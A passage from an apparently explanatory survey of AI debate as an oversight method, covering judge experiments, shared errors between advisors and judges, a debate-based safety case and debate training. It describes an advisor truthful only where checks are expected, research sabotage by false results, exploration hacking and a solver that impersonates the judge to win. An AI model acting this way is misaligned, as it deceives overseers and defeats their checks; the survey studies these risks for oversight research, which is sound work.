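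The larger models had probably seen most of these facts in training, so debate could add little. Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold a true or a false view of the whole subject, so that some judges would start out wrong. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, debate mostly reinforced the assigned view. Accuracy rose from 91% to 93% among judges given the true view and fell from 13% to 8% among those given the false view. Consultancy lowered accuracy from 92% to 75% in the first group and raised it from 11% to 21% in the second. A lone consultant could persuade this judge to abandon either view, but a debate always included an argument for the view it already held.

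Other models behaved differently. Under the same instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50% to 60%, with gains in both groups. The instructions also conflicted, since they told judges to answer from the assigned perspective but revise it if the debate gave good enough reasons. Judges that seemed unwilling to change their answers may therefore sometimes have been following the instruction to keep to that perspective.

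### Votes and discussion

Several judges together may be more accurate than one unreliable judge. Carro and colleagues put 216 participants into 72 groups of three, matching people who had read the same debate, and took each group's majority verdict as its answer. Group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they weighted each vote by the person's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest score people reached in any version of the experiment.

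Part of this gain comes from majority voting itself. If three people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right about 65% of the time, but if each is right only 45% of the time, it is right about 43% of the time. Voting therefore improves accuracy only when individual judges are usually right, and here the debate made them so.

Weighting verdicts by confidence could help because more confident people were right more often. Among participants who had just read a debate, 61% were right, compared with 74% of those who put their confidence at 75 or more. A developer could act on the confident verdicts and send the rest for further review, though this would leave most cases undecided.

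Discussing the debate in groups of two to four did not make people more accurate. Their accuracy was 63% after reading the debate and 62% after discussing it, though their average confidence rose by five points.

Voting didn't significantly improve accuracy among model judges, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. In panels of the same model, a judge in the minority was more likely to switch to the majority's answer when its own answer was right than when it was wrong. Discussion did help seven-judge panels made up of different models with different assigned personas, raising their accuracy from 58% to 64%. But Carro and colleagues changed the models and the personas together, so it's unclear which change made the difference.

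### Why the results differ

In nearly all of these experiments, debaters could argue however they liked, unlike in the theoretical protocols, where the rules force them to narrow the dispute to one small claim. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) studies this looser format. When the rules don't lead to a claim the judge can check, the outcome depends heavily on the judge and the subject, and how well debate appears to work depends on what researchers compare it with.

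Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between judge and debaters is moderate. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to its debaters to learn from them, and Gemma 3 4B too weak to follow them. Kenton and colleagues had similarly found that debate sometimes lowered accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Human judges fit this pattern less well. They were presumably further in ability from Claude Opus 4.5 than any of the larger models were, yet they gained the most. They also knew the least about the subjects, so a debate could give them new information, and they may be better than small models at noticing when one side's argument is inconsistent.

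Studies also disagree about what happens as debaters improve. Kenton and colleagues found that stronger debaters made judges somewhat more accurate. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) measured how the outcomes of several oversight games change with the general ability of the models playing them. In its debates, which used questions designed to elicit false answers, the judge did better as its own ability rose. The debaters' scores stayed flat, as expected when one debater's win is the other's loss. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary of the paper, at a given gap in ability, debate let the weaker model supervise the stronger one successfully more often than three other games did, but success in every game declined as the supervised model grew stronger. This decline and the improvement Kenton and colleagues found could both be right over different ranges if there is a best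 size of gap, but nobody has yet varied the gap widely enough on one set of questions to find out.

When a debater objects to a claim about a program or a rule, the judge can check the objection by tracing the program on a given input or comparing the rule with a worked example. Most factual claims are harder to check. If Claude Opus 4.5 cites a date that the judge has never come across, the judge can assess only whether it sounds right and whether the opponent disputes it. Debate can still help with such claims, as it did for Carro and colleagues' participants, but more of that help depends on believing one of the debaters.

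Results also depend on whether the answers that researchers treat as correct are right. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues found that judges accepted 90% of supposedly wrong programs after debate, but only 30% when they saw the program alone. The cause was faulty tests. One task required a daily series that included both the start and end dates, but its test counted only nine values as correct for 1 to 10 January. Both advisors' programs produced ten, and the judge was marked wrong for rightly accepting them. An automated review flagged problems in 57% of the tasks. Bad tests can make debate look worse than it is, because debate draws attention to the points where a task and its tests conflict.

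Debate nearly always beats consultancy, but that can be because consultancy harms the judge's performance. When gpt-oss-20B judged mathematics, its macro-F1 was 0.75 with the answer alone, 0.68 after the author had defended the answer (consultancy), and 0.75 after a debate. Elasky and colleagues count this as one of five improvements, but the judge did just as well with the answer alone. Qwen3-4B scored 0.63 on mathematics with the answer alone and 0.58 after a debate. For these two judges, adding a critic at best reversed the harm done by the author's defence. But in the first three pairings in the table, debate also clearly beat the answer alone.

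A fair test must also account for what judges already know. *Confirmation bias* reanalyses earlier work in which a simple form of oversight seemed to help, and considers how people would have done with a much simpler strategy, which starts with answering the question themselves if they know the answer. Kenton and colleagues made a similar comparison by having the judge answer alone, and Carro and colleagues did so by recording each judge's answer before the debate. By that test, debate has helped people who knew little about the subject, but only some of the models that judged without hidden evidence.

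## Trust in advisors who know what the judge knows

A judge who can't check one claim has often checked other claims from the same advisor. A doctor who asks an AI model about a rare disease has probably asked it about common ones before and liked the answers. If the model has the same knowledge as the doctor and makes the same mistakes, all of those answers will have looked right. Expertise overlap is the extent to which an advisor's knowledge and errors match the judge's.

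The model and the doctor can agree for three reasons. Both may know that aspirin thins the blood, which is shared knowledge. Both may have learned a dose that later trials found to be too high, which is a shared error. Or both may think that dying patients are usually better off at home than in hospital, which is a shared opinion that no trial could settle. In all three cases, the doctor will think the model gives good answers. Only someone with the right answers could tell the shared knowledge from the shared error.

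### Agreement as a sign of reliability

A judge who never learns the right answers can still count how often an advisor agrees with its own. Suppose a judge answers yes-or-no questions and is right 70% of the time. An advisor is right with probability a, and its errors have nothing to do with the judge's. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − a) = 0.3 + 0.4a

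An advisor who tosses a coin agrees with the judge half the time, and a perfect one agrees 70% of the time. More accurate advisors agree more often, so the judge can work out an advisor's accuracy, a, from the agreement rate.

A judge can't reliably estimate an advisor's accuracy from how often they agree if their errors aren't independent. Suppose the judge is right 70% of the time and two advisors are each right 80% of the time. Advisor A errs only on questions the judge also gets wrong, so A and the judge are both right on 70% of questions and both wrong on 20%, and they agree on 90%. Advisor B errs independently and agrees with the judge on 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 62%. A judge who assumes independent errors will estimate B's accuracy correctly. The same calculation for A gives an impossible 150%, so the judge can only conclude that A never makes a mistake.

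| | Advisor A | Advisor B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement with the judge | 90% | 62% |
| Accuracy the judge infers | 100% | 80% |
| Chance that an answer is right if both give it | 78% | 90% |
| Chance that the advisor is right if they disagree | 100% | 63% |
| Judge's accuracy if it resolves every disagreement correctly | 80% | 94% |

A's agreement is weaker evidence than B's, although the judge will find it more reassuring. A is most valuable when it disagrees with the judge, because it is then always right, but it disagrees on only one question in ten. However carefully the judge looks into those disagreements, its accuracy can't exceed 80%, because it and A agree on the wrong answer to 20% of the questions.

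A judge that knew its own accuracy could spot the problem, since no independent advisor can agree with the judge more than 70% of the time. But judges seldom know how accurate they are. Two independent people who are each right 95% of the time would also agree on about 90% of questions, so A may lead the judge to overrate itself as well.

### A perfect record on the claims that can be checked

A's flattering record is an accident, but an advisor could produce one deliberately by telling the truth whenever the judge can check and saying whatever suits it otherwise.

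Suppose a judge thinks an advisor is 60% likely to be honest and competent, 30% likely to be careless, getting one claim in ten wrong, and 10% likely to be strategic in the way just described. The judge checks 100 claims and finds them all true. A careless advisor would manage that about once in 38,000 attempts, so the judge can rule out carelessness. But an honest advisor and a strategic one would both pass every check, so honesty is still six times as likely as strategy. The probability that the advisor is honest therefore rises from 60% to about 86%, and the probability that it is strategic rises from 10% to about 14%.

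A judge who treats those 100 claims as a random sample of everything the advisor says will instead conclude that at most about 3% of the advisor's claims are false. But the sample isn't random, because the judge checked only the claims it was able to check, and a strategic advisor knows which those are.

The closest thing to a test of this is the work by Jones and colleagues described earlier, in which chatbots that had been right four times in a row persuaded nearly every student of a wrong answer. But those chatbots weren't choosing when to mislead, and the experimenters had shown the students the correct answers.

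### Trust with and without feedback

*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2019) tested how people judge advisors when nobody tells them who was right. Participants saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second, then said which box had more dots and how confident they were. They then heard an advisor's opinion in a recorded voice and could revise their answer. The computer adjusted the difficulty so that each participant was right about 70% of the time. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

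In the first experiment, with 46 participants, the advisors' errors were independent of the participant's. People trusted the more accurate advisors more, with no reliable difference between those who got feedback and those who didn't, although in the group without feedback alone, the effect on trust ratings fell just short of significance. So people can learn something about an advisor without seeing a correct answer, as the formula predicts.

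In the second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung separated accuracy from agreement. The accurate advisor was right 80% of the time and agreed with the participant 60% of the time, while the agreeable advisor was right 60% of the time and agreed 80% of the time. When the participant was right, each advisor agreed about 79% of the time. When the participant was wrong, the agreeable advisor agreed 83% of the time and the accurate one 17%. Agreement from the agreeable advisor was therefore weak evidence that the participant was wrong.

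Without feedback, people's trust ratings followed agreement and showed no sign of following accuracy. With feedback, the ratings followed accuracy more than agreement, but agreement still raised trust, even though the tone gave people a direct way to learn how accurate each advisor was. Without feedback, the more accurate advisors still influenced people's answers somewhat more, though this effect was only just significant and people didn't report trusting those advisors more.

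Pescetelli and Yeung use confidence to explain the second result. People tend to be surer when they are right, so they can count a disagreement more heavily against an advisor when they felt sure of their own answer. A judge that does this can discover that an advisor is better than itself, which it could never learn by only counting agreements.

But using confidence to judge advisors can mislead a judge who is confidently wrong. A third experiment, which analysed data from 48 people, used three advisors with the same accuracy and the same overall rate of agreement. One tended to agree when participants were right and confident, another when they were right but unsure, and the third did both equally. Without feedback, people put the most trust in the advisor who backed their confident answers, though the difference between that advisor and the one who backed their unsure answers could have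 been due to chance. With feedback, they put more trust in the advisor who backed their unsure answers than in the one who backed their confident answers. That makes sense, because agreement is more useful to someone who might otherwise change a correct answer.

The researchers also simulated groups of agents that started with opposite biases and learned whom to trust from one another's answers. When feedback was rare and the evidence weak, agents came to trust those who shared their bias, although both groups were equally accurate.

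### Advisors that err like people

Judging dots is very different from judging arguments. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022) used more realistic questions: whether a person in a photograph was over 21, whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years, and whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet again. Of the 901 participants, 305 answered without help, and the researchers used their answers to identify which questions people find hard. The other 596 answered with a simulated decision aid. Some aids made their mistakes on the questions that people most often got wrong, and others on the questions that people found easiest. Within each task, the researchers compared aids with the same accuracy.

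Participants rated the human-like aids about 6 percentage points more accurate than the aids that weren't human-like, even after seeing the right answer to each of the first 25 questions. So feedback hadn't removed the advantage of overlap here either. When an aid contradicted a participant's first answer, the participant switched 43% of the time if the aid was human-like and 26% if it wasn't.

The aids that were not human-like still changed more answers in total, because they contradicted people on 57% of questions, compared with 26% for the human-like aids. They also raised accuracy slightly more, though the difference was barely significant.

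Overlap seems to have made the aids' errors harder to catch. The researchers' statistical model implies that people who disagreed with a human-like aid switched to its answer 47% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong, compared with 36% and 12% for an unlike aid. J, the difference between the two rates, measures discrimination and is therefore about 0.13 for human-like aids and 0.23 for unlike ones. The unlike aids made their mistakes on easy questions, where people could spot them. However, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found no evidence that varying the similarity helps people tell good advice from bad, and both kinds of aid were artificial extremes.

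Shared opinions have a less straightforward effect than shared errors. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* describes an experiment in which 121 people chose among three AI advisors on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to turn down a promotion to spend more time with one's children. One advisor recommended what the participant's values favoured but gave reasons based on a competing value. Another appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite choice. The third matched on both. People most often wanted to consult the advisor that shared their values but disagreed with their decision, choosing it 40% of the time. That preference weakened when they imagined using the advisors for new tasks. When the advisor would act on their behalf, they chose no advisor 38% of the time. Because the dilemmas had no right answers, the experiment could not show whether people's preferences among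 advisors lead to mistakes.

### Model judges that resemble the models they judge

When the judge is an AI model, developers can measure overlap directly on questions with known answers. For yes-or-no questions, a common measure compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if their errors were independent:

overlap = (actual agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

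In the example above, the expected agreement is 62%, so overlap with the judge is 0.74 for advisor A and 0 for advisor B. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended this measure to multiple-choice questions. Their version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option.

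In one study, nine models marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions without access to the right answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose multiple-choice answers resembled their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama got more of the multiple-choice versions right (51% compared with 41%).

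Models similar to the judge might get higher marks because they are better, so Goel and colleagues also controlled for accuracy. The correlations between similarity and marks then ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the nine judges, all statistically significant. They don't establish that similarity causes higher marks. Testing that would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse, which Goel and colleagues call an open problem.

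The favouritism needn't involve trust, because these judges had no record of the advisors' past accuracy. A judge would produce the same pattern if it worked out its own answer and marked any other answer wrong, since it would accept every mistake it shared. In the earlier example, it would mark A right 90% of the time and B right 62% of the time. The result is good evidence that model judges miss the errors they share, but weak evidence that they rely on what an advisor tells them.

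Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models in five bands of accuracy. The more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. These models are old by the standards of late 2026. If the trend has continued, a developer who picks a judge from another company will get a less independent judge than they might expect.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

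A person who consults an AI model can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, without evaluating anything the model says. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of a set of two-option questions and guesses the rest, which gives 70% accuracy. A model is right on 75% of the questions, and is equally accurate on the ones the person knows and the ones they don't. If the person answers what they know and copies the model on everything else, they will be right on 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75, or 85%.

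Now suppose the model knows everything the person knows. All of its errors then fall among the other 60% of questions, where it is right only 58% of the time. The same policy gives 75% accuracy, which is what the model would score alone. The person has seen the model answer correctly on every question they can judge, and has followed it on questions where it does little better than chance.

*Confirmation bias* argues that this policy probably explains part of a well-known 2022 result. Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people chatting with a model did better than either the model or people working alone. On factual questions, conversations that ended in a right answer were shorter, averaging 4.5 turns compared with 5.6, and people did best when they asked the model nothing. The improvement therefore doesn't seem to have come from cross-examination, although harder questions may also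 just take longer to discuss. The researchers found no such pattern on questions about long stories, which nobody could have answered from memory.

For their own main experiment, they chose questions that few participants could answer unaided. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first estimate, saw an answer from GPT-4 that they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes on online research. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Participants' final answers were right 73% or 74% of the time, depending on whether they also had a list of research questions from GPT-4, so they did no better than if they had copied its answers.

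Participants moved towards GPT-4's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right. But doing research still made them more confident in its wrong answers. When they found nothing against the answer, many took that as evidence for it. One, who had accepted a wrong answer about hearsay, wrote: "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." The researchers describe this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour whatever supports an existing belief.

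Pescetelli and Yeung, and Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, measured how overlap increases trust and willingness to take advice. But their participants answered one kind of question throughout and could always form a view of their own. None of these studies measured how much people believe an advisor on claims they can't check after it has earned their trust through overlap on claims they can. It is plausible to infer that such trust carries over, given how readily people in the GPT-4 experiment followed a model they knew to be usually right, but the size of the effect is unknown.

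### Whether an opponent helps

In a debate with assigned sides, one debater always contradicts the judge's first answer, so the judge at least hears a case against it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested this on 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued from supplied sources over three rounds, and judges could ask questions. Each protocol had 448 sessions.

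The consultancy sessions show what happens when a lone advisor agrees with the judge. The table gives the percentage of sessions in which the judge's final answer matched the consultant's.

| Consultant's position | Consultant right | Consultant wrong | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the judge's first answer | 90% | 81% | 0.09 |
| Opposite to the judge's first answer | 75% | 51% | 0.24 |

Judges were worse at detecting a wrong consultant who agreed with them. Among judges with mainstream beliefs, 91% kept an answer that the consultant supported, whether it was right or wrong. Some would have kept it without any advice, so this figure doesn't measure reliance alone, but hearing a weak case for their own answer didn't prompt most of them to reconsider it.

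The next table compares accuracy before and after each protocol.

| Judges | Before consultancy | After consultancy | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs | 63.4% | 56.0% | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 59.3% | 64.3% | 62.0% | 69.0% |

Both groups were about equally accurate after debate. Compared with consultancy, debate raised accuracy by 15 percentage points for the mainstream group and by under 5 points for the sceptics. The sceptics' gain could be chance, as could the difference between the two groups' gains. Judges' confidence was also more realistic after debate. On a standard measure of squared error, they scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, where lower is better and always saying 50% scores 0.25.

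Debate did this mainly by protecting right answers. Judges with mainstream beliefs abandoned a right answer in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates. They corrected a wrong one in 15.5% of sessions under both protocols, even though every debate included an advocate for the right answer and only about half the consultancies did. Among all judges who began confident and wrong, 33% changed their minds after a debate and 42% after a consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance. An opponent seems to stop an advisor from talking judges out of what they know. These results give no sign that debate is better than consultancy at correcting judges' mistakes, and a judge who shares an advisor's errors would need that correction. Carro and colleagues found that debate corrected many false beliefs, but people who started with a false view of the broader subject were still wrong more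 often than right afterward. An opponent also doesn't remove a judge's other biases, such as the weakness for jargon and length that Liu and colleagues exploited.

### When the debaters share the blind spot

All this assumes that at least one debater has the right answer. Suppose one model answers yes-or-no questions, another criticises its answers, and each is right 80% of the time. If they err independently, both are wrong on only 4% of questions, and an answer that both support is right 94% of the time. If they make exactly the same errors, both are wrong on 20%, and the critic's support is no evidence that an answer is right. If the judge makes those errors too, as with advisor A's, neither the models nor the judge will object to them.

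If the model is wrong, a critic that chooses its own position will endorse the error. Assigning the debaters opposite sides gives some protection, because one of them then has to argue for the right answer. That debater may find good evidence while looking for arguments, but it will be arguing against what the model has learned, before a judge inclined to agree with the other side.

This conflicts with the original proposal for debate, in which the two debaters are copies of one model. Copies are equally able, but they share more errors than any other pair would. The shared errors may not matter much when one copy lies, since the other can often detect that the statement is false, but they do matter for honest mistakes, which neither copy can detect.

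### Remedies

The simplest proposal is for judges to write down an answer before they hear any advice, but this does little by itself. Participants in the experiments on dots, decision aids, COVID-19 claims and online research all did so, and they still favoured advisors who agreed with them or grew more confident in wrong advice. An early answer is more useful to whoever runs the system. It allows independent judgments with a tie-breaker, which Berger and colleagues found more accurate than ordinary advice. It also lets developers calculate overlap on questions with known answers, and so discount agreement that comes from shared errors.

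A second opinion might make people rely less on a single advisor. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, had people decide whether film reviews were positive or negative with help from an AI model that was right on 15 of the 20 reviews. In the first experiment, with 428 participants, some people also saw another person's verdict on every review. Those people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones. The effect on wrong answers was larger, but there were three times as many right ones, and overall accuracy didn't clearly change. A second experiment, with 516 people, gave similar results whether the researchers attributed the second opinion to a person or to another AI.

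Lu and colleagues chose the people who gave second opinions by how often they agreed with the AI, not by how accurate they were. The group that disagreed most matched the AI on only 30% of reviews. Since the AI was right on 75%, that group was right on at most 55%. The experiment therefore tested the effect of disagreement, which made people more doubtful of everything. Second opinions from experts might do better.

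In a third experiment, with 336 participants, people could ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. The evidence is weaker because participants chose whether to ask. Still, a judge that asks for a critic only when unsure would avoid many needless objections to right answers. But it would never ask about an error it shares with the advisor, because it would be sure of the answer.

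Using judges or advisors that make different errors addresses the problem more directly. Carro and colleagues found that in mixed panels of models, judges in the minority gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, while the reverse happened in panels of a single model. But neither kind of panel significantly improved the accuracy of model judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports that GPT-4o was right 70% of the time without a persona and 77% with personas based on the human participants' backgrounds and beliefs, though it isn't clear that the personas led it to make different errors. Different errors seem to help in training. When Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, the larger models improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes, even after accounting for the gap in accuracy.

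However, advisors unlike the judge have drawbacks. People in the decision-aid experiment took less notice of such advisors when they disagreed with them, so much of the advisors' extra knowledge went unused. Developers can confirm that two models make different errors on questions with known answers, but they have to assume that this also holds on the questions that matter most, where nobody knows the answer.

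None of these measures would expose an advisor that is truthful only where it expects a check. To do that, someone has to check claims that the advisor has no reason to expect anyone to check. Suppose the advisor lies in a fifth of the claims that an ordinary judge can't assess, and experts audit a random one in twenty of those claims. After 300 such claims, the experts will have checked 15 and will have had about a 96% chance of catching at least one lie. If the advisor lies in only one claim in a hundred, they will need to check about 300 out of 6,000 for a similar chance. An audit can't cover claims that even experts can't check, and the advisor may know which claims those are.

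## Whether the guarantees hold for trained models

Draughts ends in a draw if both players play perfectly, but nobody would infer from this that two particular players will draw. The theorems about debate have the same limitation. They describe debaters who play their best strategies before a judge with known abilities. Training produces a model that did well in the debates it happened to have, before the judge it happened to face. For a guarantee to cover such a model, four further premises have to hold:

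- Training finds good play, so the model doesn't settle for a strategy that a better opponent would beat.
- The judge's errors are no easier to exploit than the truth is to defend.
- The two sides keep opposing each other.
- Honesty learned in debates carries over to the work people use the model for.

### A safety case based on debate

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that people can safely use a system in a particular setting. In 2025 UK AISI sketched one for an AI agent, trained by debate, that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it questions, it works for perhaps 12 hours and returns something like a research paper, and they then reset the data centre. The main worry is that the agent will sabotage the research, for instance by reporting false results. The argument makes four claims:

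1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, in which neither could do much better with any other strategy, however different.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. While the agent is in use, its error rate stays below a limit, ε, because developers keep training it on its real work.
4. An agent with an error rate of ε can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

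The theorems support only part of the second claim. They show that debate gives roughly the same answers as a much longer process in which the debaters spell out every argument and counterargument and people judge every branch. Someone still has to show that this process would reach the truth. Elasky and colleagues test a prerequisite, whether debate makes a weak judge more accurate on tasks with known answers, but their experiments involve no training.

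The fourth claim is hard to establish because ε is an average. Suppose sabotage takes at least five bad actions in one run, and the agent takes 1,000 actions per run and gets one in 1,000 wrong on average. If its errors are independent, five or more will fall in the same run about once in 270 runs. But an agent that concentrated its errors could make five in every fifth run and none in the others, with the same average. In UK AISI's sketch, the developers reset the data centre after each run to make such coordination harder, though UK AISI concedes that copies of one model might coordinate anyway. It also says that the argument as a whole isn't strong with current techniques, so the sketch is useful mainly for identifying the missing evidence.

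### Learning an answer from verdicts

In the idealised protocols, a debater has a winning strategy exactly when its answer is right. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, point out that this doesn't mean the debater can find the strategy. Similarly, checking a finished sudoku doesn't teach anyone how to solve the next one.

In this model, questions arrive one at a time. A Proposer gives a yes-or-no answer and argues for it, a Responder argues against it, and the judge says which answer the debate supports. The debaters see the verdict but are never told the right answer. They also don't know exactly how the judge decides, though they know a set of possible judges that includes the real one.

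Each possible judge, v, determines the right answer to every question. The answer y to a question x is right if

∃p₁ ∀r₁ ∃p₂ ∀r₂ … ∃pₙ ∀rₙ: v(x, p₁, r₁, …, pₙ, rₙ) = y.

In words, the Proposer has a first argument, p₁, such that for every reply, r₁, it has a second argument, and so on until the judge says y. Earlier theory mostly assumes that the debaters know v, which would let them always work out the right answer. Lechner and colleagues instead count the wrong answers that the Proposer gives while the debaters are still learning about v.

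One of their examples shows how learning can fail. Suppose the same question comes up every day, and the Proposer can support its answer with argument A or argument B. One argument is decisive, so the judge gives the right answer whatever the Responder says. The other is weak, and the judge adopts whichever answer the Responder names. Neither debater knows which argument is which. The Proposer starts with a random answer and argument, keeps them as long as it wins, and tries another combination when it loses.

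If the Responder always names the opposite answer, only the right answer with the decisive argument can win, and the Proposer finds that combination after 1.5 losses on average. If the Responder instead always repeats the Proposer's answer, a quarter of the time the Proposer will start with the wrong answer and the weak argument, win every day and never change. Over 1,000 days, the Proposer will therefore give at least 250 wrong answers on average, compared with at most 1.5 against the Responder that disagrees.

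A standard theoretical objective allows the Responder to give in like this. Under that objective, each debater minimises its losses against the worst possible opponent. The Responder's worst opponent always has an irrefutable argument, so the Responder loses every round whatever it does, and all its strategies count as equally good. Lechner and colleagues propose minimising regret instead, which for the Responder means counting only losses in rounds it could have won. They prove that the number of wrong answers never exceeds the two debaters' combined regret. A Responder trained on its actual wins and losses would probably learn to contest weak arguments anyway, so the example is better read as a warning about how to state the objective than as a prediction about trained models.

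Even debaters who minimise regret can learn badly if they are opponents. In another example, the verdict on most questions depends on a detail the Proposer can't predict, so it must expect to lose half of those debates however well it plays. It could learn the answer to the one remaining question from a single verdict. But if it guessed at random every time that question came up, it would still lose no more than half the time, so it can meet the worst-case standard without learning. Opposed debaters can therefore be wrong in half of all rounds, whereas debaters who cooperate to find the truth make at most one mistake.

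For cooperating debaters, Lechner and colleagues define a debate learning dimension, d, as the number of mistakes that even the best deterministic strategy can't avoid. They calculate it from a tree of every possible answer, debate and verdict. The environment chooses the questions and verdicts that cause the most mistakes, and each path is scored against the set of right answers that fits the verdicts and gives the highest count of mistakes. If d is infinite, no deterministic strategy can limit the number of mistakes.

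In debate, k false verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to k × d, whereas in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each guess, k false labels need not cause many more than k mistakes over a long run. A debate judge who is wrong 1% of the time might therefore train a model that is wrong much more often. But these are worst cases in an abstract setting. A language model already knows a lot about the world and how people judge when debate training starts, so it may need far fewer verdicts than a debater that starts from nothing.

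### Whether training finds good play

Some theory supports the idea that training can find good play. According to Lechner and colleagues, two earlier papers give efficient learning methods under which the debaters' average play approaches an equilibrium. But the papers assume that the equilibrium answer is correct and that each debater can use an optimiser to find good responses. UK AISI notes that equilibria are quick to compute in games small enough to write out as a table, but calls this weak evidence because debate between language models isn't such a game. It also warns that much of a model's knowledge may consist of rules of thumb, which might take enormous arguments to spell out step by step.

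A model could also avoid good play on purpose. In exploration hacking, a model never tries certain strategies, so training can't reinforce them. A debater might never use a particular counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. In 2026 Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that weaker judges and longer debates slowed the recovery of models made to underperform. UK AISI describes the lack of any guarantee against exploration hacking as a major gap in its safety case. One of its proposed tests is to freeze one debater and train its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding back.

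Using the right rewards may not be enough to make the guarantees hold for trained models. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play prover-estimator debate on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but their title still describes the outcome as a failure of incentives.

### What training has achieved

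Early attempts to train debaters, such as Ansh Radhakrishnan's in 2023, didn't make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first success in 2024. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael trained a model by having it debate itself about stories that the judge couldn't see. They argued that judgments should improve with training as long as models improve at refuting arguments as fast as they improve at making them. But they assigned the sides, so the model practised defending wrong answers half the time. The experiment therefore showed that training debaters can help a judge, but it didn't show that training makes a model's own answers more accurate.

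In August 2026 Kenton and colleagues tested the second possibility. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that never changed. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems by itself. The trained model started slightly below that and soon overtook it. The researchers compared four kinds of training:

- **Solution only.** The judge reads the model's solution and decides whether the final answer is right. This is ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback.
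- **Solution and critique.** The model also plays a critic, which comments on the solution before the judge decides.
- **Solution, critique and rebuttal.** The solver also replies to the critic.
- **True answers.** A program compares the final answer with the right one, which shows roughly what a perfect judge could achieve.

With the solution only, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critique, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. With true answers, the peak was 77.3%, so adding the critique closed about 45% of the gap between solution-only AI feedback and true answers.

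The difference in the judge's behaviour was more striking. With no critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, and its verdicts became less correlated with the truth. With a critic, the verdicts stayed correlated with the truth for much longer.

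Holding accuracy steady may matter more than gaining the extra two points. Developers can stop training when accuracy peaks only if they can measure it, and they can't do that on the tasks that most need debate.

The comparison has some weaknesses. It pools four debate runs and three solution-only runs, and there was only one run with true answers. The statistics treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledge makes the results look more certain than they are. Debate training also used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver, so debate might have partly delayed judge hacking instead of preventing it. Accuracy did level off about 40% of the way through training and then hold, but the researchers don't report a solution-only run slowed to match.

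Other changes to the format didn't help. When the judge chose between two solutions, judge hacking began sooner, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Requiring short, numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made the later decline worse.

### Whether the truth is easier to defend than the judge is to exploit

Debate training levelled off 2.6 points below what the same model achieved with true answers. Either training hadn't found the best strategy, or the best strategy against this judge wasn't to be right as often as possible. Kenton and colleagues ran two side experiments that suggest the judge was at least part of the problem. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. It could recognise more errors than it could convince the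 judge of, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or its verdicts were too noisy to learn from.

Experiments by Kenton and colleagues in 2024 had already shown something similar. Of 12 debates about logical reasoning that the strongest judge got wrong, 11 failed because of the judge's own errors in logic. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument.

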